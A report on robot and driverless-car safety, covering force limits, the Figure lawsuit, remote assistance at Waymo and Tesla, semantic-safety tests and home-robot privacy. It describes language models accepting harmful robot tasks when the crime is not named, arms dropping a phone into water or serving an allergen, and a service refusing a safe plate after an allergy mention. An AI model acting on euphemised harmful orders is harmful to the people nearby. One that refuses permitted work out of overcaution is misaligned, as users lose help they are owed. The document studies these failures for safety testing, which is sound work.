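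Low speed and padding make a blow less harmful, but they don't help when a robot slowly presses someone against a wall. Protecting against this requires limiting how hard the robot's motors can push, which also limits useful work. A 20 kg suitcase weighs 196 newtons, so a robot limited to 150 newtons couldn't lift it. The software could allow more force for heavy lifting, but the robot could then press on a person just as hard. A heavy load also makes contact harder to detect, because a light touch changes the force on the motors only slightly.

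Soft bodies have a similar drawback. A flexible arm bends under load, so it can't carry as much or place a plate as accurately as a rigid one. Padding also doesn't protect people from a knife or hot iron in the robot's hand.

Another approach is to store less energy in the drives. Most electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so robots use gears to trade speed for torque. At the joint, gears with a ratio of $N$ multiply the motor's torque by $N$ but its rotor's inertia by $N^2$. With a ratio of 100, a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² adds the equivalent of 4 kg at a hand half a metre from the joint. With a ratio of 10, it adds only 40 grams, and a person can push the arm away easily. But the same motor then provides only a tenth of the torque, and a larger motor would bring back some of the weight and inertia.

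Vargas reports that 1X uses tendons in NEO's hands. Tendons are cables that pull the joints, so designers can keep heavy motors out of the fingers. This makes a blow from the hand gentler but does little to reduce the weight of a falling robot.

Safety standards for humanoids working outside cages are far from ready, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*. Erikk Cass of the AI-data company iMerit told him that if a robot has to rely on collision avoidance, something went wrong much earlier in its decision-making. Cass wants companies to show that their robots learn from every failure. That is reasonable, although iMerit has a commercial interest in robot training. But learning from failures can't replace physical limits, because the robot has to fail first, and someone may be standing next to it when it does.

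### The lawsuit against Figure

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

The most specific allegation concerns impact tests that Gruendel ran in July 2025. He says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that most of the complaint's robot references are to Figure 02, an earlier model than the Figure 03 now in use.

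Gruendel also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door. He says he tried to get an emergency stop button added, and that Figure cooperated at first, then more or less abandoned the work. He also alleges that the company dropped another safety feature because someone disliked its appearance, and weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. According to the complaint, Figure had no formal safety procedures or incident-reporting system when he arrived.

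Figure denies the allegations. In an email to CNBC quoted by Futurism, a spokesperson said the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called his claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise and praise only weeks before he was fired. If true, that would count against Figure's explanation, but it wouldn't show that the robots were as dangerous as he says.

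No court had tested any of the claims at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026). The complaint, as Gizmodo reports it, doesn't show whether the refrigerator punch came from a learned policy, ordinary software or a broken part. If a motor or its controller failed, a check on the policy's proposed movements might not have stopped the punch. A weaker motor would have softened it whatever the cause.

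## Human supervisors and remote operators

Companies also rely on people in the driver's seat or at a screen hundreds of kilometres away to catch mistakes that onboard checks miss. How much these people can prevent depends on what they notice and how many seconds they have to act.

### Why drivers stop watching

A driver who supervises a car has to watch for mistakes that become rarer as the system improves. If $f$ is the number of dangerous mistakes per kilometre and $m$ is the share that the driver fails to correct, the crash rate is:

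$$c = f \times m$$

Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 km and the driver misses 1% of them. The car then crashes once every 100,000 km. If engineers reduce the mistakes to one every 10,000 km but the driver relaxes and misses 10%, the crash rate stays the same. If the driver misses 20%, it doubles. These numbers are invented, but experiments confirm that people relax.

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out simulated flight tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They caught the failures well when watching the gauges was their only task, which suggests that people miss failures when they have other tasks to do.

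Victor and colleagues tested 76 drivers on a track in 2018. After half an hour of nearly faultless assisted driving, the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them still hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A driver-monitoring camera can track where a driver is looking, but it can't detect whether she understands that she has to act.

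Even an alert driver has little time to step in when a self-driving car fails to brake. A car approaching a stop sign at 72 km/h would normally start braking gently about 67 metres before it, and a driver who brakes hard can stop in about 25 metres. That leaves her 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds, to realise the car isn't braking and press the pedal. Someone driving by hand doesn't have this problem, because she already knows whether she is about to brake.

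### Fatal crashes with Tesla's driver assistance engaged

A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla's data confirmed driver assistance was engaged.

In Mesa, Arizona, another Model 3 was stopped on a freeway with driver assistance engaged when a vehicle hit it from behind, killing the Tesla's driver. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, notes a nearly identical death in Florida weeks earlier. The cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, or Tesla's software may have stopped them, as it is designed to do when a driver ignores repeated warnings. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, Hill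 and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more deadly crashes.

It is often impossible to tell which Tesla system was engaged. Autopilot, the older and simpler one, mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Basic Autopilot isn't designed to stop at stop signs, but Full Self-Driving (FSD) is. In Buena Vista, the driver may therefore have been using Autopilot on a road it couldn't handle, or FSD may have failed at something it was designed to do. The first would mostly be a problem with where Tesla lets drivers use Autopilot. The second would be a failure of learned control, but even that wouldn't show that reinforcement learning was at fault.

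American carmakers must report a crash if driver assistance was engaged within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle was towed. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the total. He accepts that this isn't damning in itself, because Tesla's customers probably drive the most assisted miles. But he criticizes Tesla for redacting the description of the crash in 99.9% of its reports, along with the software version and whether the system was approved for that road. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Tesla says the details are confidential business information.

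Lambert identifies crashes by converting the reported time to local time and searching the local news for a fatal crash with the same city, vehicle and hour. This can confirm that a system was engaged, but not whether it was Autopilot or FSD. The anonymous website Tesla Death nevertheless attributed 104 deaths to Autopilot and six to FSD as of late October 2026. Its split between the two systems isn't reliable, because it files an August crash in New Jersey under Autopilot even though its own headline says "Autopilot/FSD".

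### What NHTSA is asking Tesla

NHTSA can demand the information that Tesla withholds from the public. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas because cars using FSD had run red lights and entered lanes of oncoming traffic, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026).

An older investigation concerns glare, fog and dust. FSD relies entirely on cameras, so Tesla added software that is supposed to detect when they can't see properly and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Without a timely warning, the driver can't serve as an effective backup, because she may see well through glare that has blinded a camera and have no reason to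 think the car can't.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began developing an improved warning system the next day. Tesla concluded from its analysis that the improved system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects there were more crashes than Tesla reported, because of gaps in how the company labelled its data.

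On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically comes before a recall. It now covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) raises the possibility that drivers in the nine crashes didn't know that the cameras were impaired, or even that they themselves were responsible for stepping in. The agency asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. There may be a defensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that go off too often, but a silent yellow message is also easier to miss. The agency also asked for everything related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document at Tesla, which began removing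 radar from its cars in 2021.

Tesla formally says that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it doesn't make the car autonomous, but the company's publicity is less consistent. When someone asked whether they could text while using FSD, chief executive Elon Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso on the road. NHTSA asked Tesla whether statements like these overstate what the system can do.

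Tesla says a technique called direct photon counting has eliminated its cameras' problem with glare. In March, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. Tesla didn't immediately respond when Bloomberg asked about the upgraded investigation, according to TTNews.

### How a Waymo gets help

A car with nobody in the driver's seat has to handle emergencies itself. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says that Aurora's trucks should stay safe even if nobody answers a request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway.

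Waymo's reply was more detailed. When a car encounters something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, its software sends a request for help, sometimes even when it could confidently continue alone. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent certified for that kind of question. Requests range from simple ones, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car, to harder ones, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle.

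The car keeps control while it waits and usually resolves the question before the agent answers. If advice arrives, the software checks it against current conditions and can reject it. In one case, an agent proposed a route and the car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking it. The agent then goes back to the pool and may get a request from a different car.

A signal between a car and Waymo's American centres typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The whole exchange takes seconds because a person has to look at the scene and decide. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second, so remote assistance can't prevent a collision with a child who runs into the road. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. An agent in Michigan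 then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB found.

Waymo had around 70 remote agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half the agents were in the Philippines, and Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). This ratio is possible only because agents don't watch the cars continuously, so if a car's software makes a mistake with high confidence, no agent is watching to catch it.

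*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars because most requests resolve themselves. That's a fair point about the total, but Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that too.

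The senator's office also criticises the longer delay to the Philippines, which hardly matters because it adds a tenth of a second to an exchange that takes several seconds, though it would matter a great deal if the agents were driving. The office's concern that overseas agents don't need an American driving licence is more reasonable, because their advice may depend on local traffic law.

Remote workers can lose concentration too. Those at Aurora work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, keeps shifts under eight hours and gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

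### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented mistake in remote assistance happened on 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo finished updating its cars to stay stopped for school buses. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m., while the bus was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

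The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and a fourth car went by on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

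The car would have obeyed the law if it had waited. The remote agent's answer made its behaviour worse, although five human drivers at the scene broke the same law without any advice. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, including why the agent gave that answer.

Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars reject dangerous advice. The case does show a limit to those assurances. A car can reject a suggested path if its own sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has much less basis for rejecting the answer to a question that its software couldn't settle. The agent was in Michigan, which suggests that bringing all remote work back to the United States wouldn't prevent such errors.

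A second opinion might catch the error when a remote agent wrongly answers "No" about a possible school bus. Waiting a few more seconds would do almost no harm, whereas the error could kill a child. But two agents looking at the same unclear image could easily make the same mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

A team of remote operators large enough for an ordinary day can be too small when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the lights were out and added to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

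Waymo said afterwards that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

By a rough calculation, 70 agents spending 20 seconds on each request could answer 210 a minute. If 800 cars sent a request at the same moment, the last would wait almost four minutes, and each car might send another at the next dark junction. Stranded cars would also block other Waymos, which might then need help getting around them.

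Each car's caution was reasonable. The confirmation requests made sense when the fleet was small and dark traffic lights were rare, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a failed mobile network could cause a different backlog. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over by itself, but this is harder when the streets are jammed.

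### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis directly. In its reply to Markey, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

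Remote operators were driving in five Tesla robotaxi crashes, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter highly critical of Tesla. In four of them, the operator took over after the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox include no crash with a remote operator driving.

Remote operators were driving in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025 that Motorhead counts. They presumably drive only a tiny fraction of the distance, so remote driving may be much riskier per kilometre than the automated system. Part of the reason is that operators take over only where the car is already in difficulty.

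Delay makes a remote operator's job harder. Tesla gave Markey no figure for its delay. If, for example, the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes a second to react, and the brake command takes another 0.2 seconds, a car going 10 mph would travel about six metres before it started to brake. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous.

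Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five crashes, and for two of them it did not mark the field for a remote operator. Anyone who counted crashes from those fields alone would blame the software for mistakes made while a person was driving.

### Remote workers in the home

In 1X's Expert Mode, a company employee remotely guides the home robot NEO through a chore it doesn't know. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026) reported in April that remote workers would partly control the first robots delivered.

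A new chore can be safer when an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls the robot, because a person is more likely than a policy that hasn't been trained on the chore to realise that a glass is cracked or that a toddler is about to grab the tablecloth. But the operator relies on the robot's cameras, which may not show a child behind it.

Owners can mark "no-go" zones that NEO must not enter, according to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025). A zone can keep the robot away from a nursery or a staircase, but the robot could still encounter a baby who crawls out of the nursery.

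1X says NEO can lift 70 kg, more than twice its own weight, and carry 25 kg. Lifting 70 kg takes nearly 700 newtons, enough force to hurt someone if the operator misjudges a movement, even though NEO's body is soft.

Delay limits how fast an operator can safely move the robot's hand. If $d$ is the distance to the nearest thing it mustn't hit, $\tau$ is the one-way delay and $t_r$ is the operator's reaction time, the highest safe speed is roughly:

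$$v = \frac{d}{2\tau + t_r}$$

When a person operates a robot remotely, the delay counts twice because the image has to reach the operator and the command has to travel back. With a one-way delay of 0.25 seconds and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a robot hand 10 cm from a child's face should move no faster than 12.5 cm per second. At 50 cm per second, it would travel 40 cm before the stop command reached it. This calculation ignores the time the hand needs to slow down, so the real limit is lower. The robot itself therefore has to enforce limits on force and speed, even when the operator commands otherwise.

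If the connection fails, a car can often pull over, but a humanoid still has to balance and may be holding something. Continuing the last command would be dangerous. Freezing is better if the robot is holding a towel, but not if it is helping someone out of a chair. The robot could also switch back to its own policy, but the owner booked the operator because that policy didn't know the chore. The safest general response is probably to slowly put down anything it is holding and step back, which developers would have to train and test separately. Oitzman, writing about the launch, doesn't specify what NEO does when the connection fails or how much delay 1X allows.

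Direct control also takes far more labour than advice. One Waymo agent can cover dozens of cars, but an operator can control only one robot at a time. If each household used an hour a day, an operator working eight hours could serve eight homes, so 10,000 robots would need 1,250 operators a day. 1X therefore has a strong financial reason to move chores quickly from its staff to the robot's policy. Once a chore counts as learned, the owner no longer has to book an operator for it, so the robot may do it with nobody watching.

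## Harmful instructions, privacy and security in the home

A home robot can carry out an instruction correctly and still hurt someone. If its owner tells it to clear the worktop, it may put the bleach in the cupboard beside the cooking oil without spilling any or touching anyone. Limits on contact force don't prevent this kind of harm, because the danger depends on what the bottle contains and who opens the cupboard next.

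Roboticists call the ability to avoid this kind of harm semantic safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes it in terms of common-sense constraints on working around people, which are too numerous to list. For example, a robot that mistakes a walking frame for clutter and moves it into a corner may leave the person who needs it stuck in a chair.

### Asking chatbots about harmful chores

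Robots that take spoken requests often use a language model to turn each request into steps. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) gave four chatbots from December 2023 a list of tasks and told them they controlled a robot with arms. The list included 31 harmful tasks, such as theft and blackmail. In one run the chatbots rated only how difficult each task was, and in another they also rated whether it was acceptable.

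HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, accepted ten harmful tasks, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids without permission.

Wording made a large difference. All four models rejected "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. This is worrying because people who give a robot a harmful order, by mistake or on purpose, will usually describe the actions without naming the crime.

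Azeem and colleagues call a system unsafe after a single failure, as engineers would ground a new aircraft if a critical part failed in its first tests. They also count it as a failure when a chatbot rates a harmful task as feasible, which ChatGPT did 17 times. This is less convincing, because a chatbot that rates poisoning as feasible may be right about the difficulty, and in that run nobody had asked it whether the task was acceptable. The chatbots are also three years old, and each completed each run only once.

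### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests

Google DeepMind has built a series of semantic safety tests called ASIMOV. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first of these and also tested "constitutions", which are written rules for a robot's model to follow.

For the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) turned injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into 319 written scenarios and 287 short AI-generated videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, judge its severity and decide whether a proposed action would help.

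The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in 92% of the written scenarios, but top models scored only 74% at judging how an action would change the risk, a skill that matters more for a robot. Video was also harder than text, with an accuracy gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In another test, the models saw a picture and a limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kg per arm, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Even the best model broke the limit in 38.6% of cases.

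Those models are more than a year old. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and leaves the movements to a separate VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call it Google's safest model for robots. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, copied the scores from Google's chart:

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within a metre |
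|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The bottom row is a reason to treat safety claims with caution. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, published when the model came out in April, described a "substantially improved capacity to adhere to physical safety constraints". Three months later, Google's own chart showed the model following safety instructions less than half the time. Both can be true if the previous model was worse, but the April statement would have told a buyer little about how often the model follows safety instructions.

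A score of 93% also leaves many misses. If that rate held for every approach, and someone came within a metre of the robot 20 times a day, the model would miss that person more than once a day on average. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) argues that simple monitors can enforce fixed limits, such as halting when a person is within half a metre, without a language model. That seems right, and the language model would then handle only the judgements that a distance sensor can't make.

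Google doesn't present its model as a substitute for such monitors. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in places where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Those places arguably include a kitchen with a toddler in it.

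The newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to what a robot's planner does. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the test measures whether the planner refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when unsure. Google's launch announcements give no scores for it. *ARC* (2026) objects that such a test assesses a model under test conditions and can't determine what a particular robot should be allowed to do in a particular place.

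Tests with text and video measure whether a model can identify something as dangerous. A robot whose model answers every question about bleach correctly may still mistake the bottle for lemonade, recognise it too late or drop it. A robot may also accept a harmful instruction but lack the dexterity to carry it out.

### Tests on a real robot arm

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models controlling a real robot arm in 13 tabletop tasks. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone into water. Others were harmless but had a dangerous shortcut, such as carrying a drink over a laptop. The team counted potential harm as well as actual harm, so moving a knife over someone's hand counted as harmful even if the knife stayed in the gripper.

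The team then added checks on the instruction, on each action the model proposes, and on steps that may be impossible to undo, which for now means pouring and opening the gripper. A fast AI model scores each one for safety using the current camera images, and the software blocks anything that scores too low.

| Model controlling the arm | Harmful runs without the checks | Harmful runs with the checks |
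|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the phone into the water. Opus also put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous instruction. Some of Grok's harmful runs came from unsteady movement, and it hit the table and a camera.

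Thirteen runs are too few to show that an arm with these checks is safe. An arm that did harm in 20% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs without harm, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$. In simulated tests, with 276 runs for each model, the checks reduced the share of harmful runs from 11% to zero for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 9% to 6% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The checks may not account for all of the improvement in safety, because the team also gave the models written safety rules. In simulation, the check on instructions caught only about half of the unsafe ones. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the rules, refused the rest themselves. A developer could add similar written rules with almost no effort, and the checks add only about four seconds to a four-minute run.

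With the checks, the four better models each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. None of them safely moved a cleaver around a person's hand or handed someone a small knife. Some runs ended with the arm lifted and the model declining to continue. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks involving people, so simulated tests would have been misleading about how they behave around a real person.

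*Tripwire* (2026) also studied people getting in a robot's way. A robot policy working alone touched the person in 86 of 168 scenes. When an AI agent supervised the policy with monitoring programs that the agent had written, that number fell to 32. But 71 of the supervised runs ended with neither contact nor a finished task, which means much of the drop in contacts came from leaving tasks unfinished.

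### What a home robot records

The cameras a robot needs to find the laundry also record whoever is in the room. 1X's NEO has microphones too. According to Jang and colleagues, it recognises when someone is speaking to it and remembers earlier conversations. To recognise when it is being spoken to, it has to pick up speech that isn't meant for it.

Early buyers of NEO must also agree that 1X employees can see inside the home through the robot's cameras while guiding it, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. The chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the outlet, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product". TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's assurance that it doesn't sell this data or use it to build profiles of owners, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Even owners who opt out must let an operator see through the cameras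 if they want help with a chore the robot doesn't know.

According to Robots in Life's *1X NEO by 1X Technologies*, an unofficial catalogue page, the owner approves each of these sessions, can restrict their hours and can have the software blur people and mask private conversations. Blurring people doesn't hide medicine on the bedside table or a letter from the bank. It could also keep the operator from seeing that someone is frightened or in pain.

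These assurances also depend on who holds the data. 1X's *Privacy Policy* allows the company to share information with the authorities to comply with the law, and to transfer it to another company in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. Such terms are common, but a robot's records could include years of video from inside a bedroom.

Figure collects much of its household data without a robot. *Project Go-Big* describes using only first-person video of people in real homes to train the company's humanoids to find their way around. The homes belong to Brookfield, a property company with over 100,000 residential units, though Figure doesn't say how many it has filmed. Figure says it collects the video "passively" as people go about their lives, but its announcement doesn't explain what residents or their guests agreed to.

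Such recordings have leaked before. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers in Venezuela had shared pictures taken by development versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, which never went on sale, in private online groups. One showed a woman on the toilet, and another a child lying on the floor. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company whose contractors label images for training. iRobot said the people who had the vacuums were employees or paid testers who had agreed to send video, but their consent didn't stop labelling workers outside the company from leaking the pictures. iRobot ended its relationship with the contractor responsible.

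Visitors to a home usually haven't consented to a robot collecting their data. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, the developer guide for its robot models, requires developers who collect personal data to keep identifiable people away from the robot until they have been told about the collection and have consented. It also asks developers to make reasonable efforts such as blurring faces. These rules are workable in a laboratory but harder to follow in a home. NEO, for example, is advertised as able to open the door to guests, so its cameras would film them before anyone could ask for their consent.

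The OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) listed NEO as a privacy concern when the robot launched, before it had reached any customers, and reported no actual harm.

### When strangers get in

Intruders have gained access to cameras in people's homes through robot vacuums. ABC News in Australia reported in October 2024 that strangers had taken over Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities that May and used one to shout racist insults at a family in Minnesota. Ecovacs blamed stolen passwords that owners had also used elsewhere, and promised a security update. Researchers had already warned publicly that the vacuum's camera was poorly protected.

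In February 2026, The Verge reported that a man trying to control his own DJI Romo vacuum had found that he could also access about 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their live cameras and microphones. He reported the problem, and DJI said two updates that month had fixed it.

In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum described a security flaw in Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and two of its four-legged robots. The flaw could give someone nearby complete control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. The researchers who found it went public after Unitree stopped answering them. Unitree then said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out.

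These flaws do not come from how the robots learned to move, and a hand-programmed robot could have them too. The harm an intruder can do depends on the robot's physical abilities. Someone who takes over a robot vacuum can spy on a family and insult them, but with a humanoid, they could also unlock the front door or push a person over. The limits on force and speed that guard against a remote operator's mistakes must therefore also restrict anyone who logs in with the owner's password.

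### People who can't supervise

Most of these safeguards depend on a competent adult with a phone, who has to approve the operator's session, mark the rooms that are off limits and notice when the robot is about to make a mistake. A four-year-old can't do any of this, and a person with dementia might approve every request.

The same instruction can also be safe from one person and dangerous from another. Jindal and colleagues give the example of hot coffee, which a robot shouldn't hand to a child. To apply that rule, the robot has to identify who is asking and who will end up with the cup. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the person detectors used in social robots missed children more often than adults. If a home robot's detector has the same fault, the robot could fail to stop for a child, and software that uses the detector to blur people could leave the child's face visible to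 an operator.

Refusing every doubtful request can also harm users. Zhu and colleagues also tested Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, on 13 tasks adapted from their simulated ones. It did no harm in 39 runs but completed only 28% of them safely. After the user mentioned a peanut allergy, it refused to put down a plate that was safe. A refusal like that could leave someone who can't get out of bed without dinner, and the benchmark wouldn't count that as harm.

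## What the safety statistics show

Incidents with school buses and floods show how driverless cars can go wrong, but not how often they hurt people compared with human drivers. Raw crash counts can also mislead. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

### From a crash count to a comparison

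Researchers usually divide crashes by millions of miles driven, then compare the result with a benchmark, the rate for human drivers in similar conditions. They have to count the same thing on both sides. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company reports every crash that any of its cars is in, so the fair benchmark is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet of average drivers look almost 80% worse than average. (The American average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash seems to count crashes. Counted by vehicle, it would be about 490,000 km.)

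Human crash rates also vary by location. For the human benchmark on its safety site, Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

People also fail to report many crashes, while robotaxi companies have to report even fairly small ones. If police never hear about a share $u$ of human crashes, the true rate is:

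$$r_{\text{human}} = \frac{r_{\text{police}}}{1-u}$$

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Corrected for this, Waymo's overall benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for its own cars is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the result doesn't depend much on the correction. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

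In its comparison with police crash records, Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because those records also leave out untouched vehicles. This makes the counts consistent but leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The comparison would exclude this crash because nothing touched the Waymo.

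### Waymo's own figures

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covered 56.7 million miles and compared Waymo's crash rates with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes involving a single vehicle were also significantly less frequent. In an earlier study of 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark.

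Waymo's safety site now applies much the same method to 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
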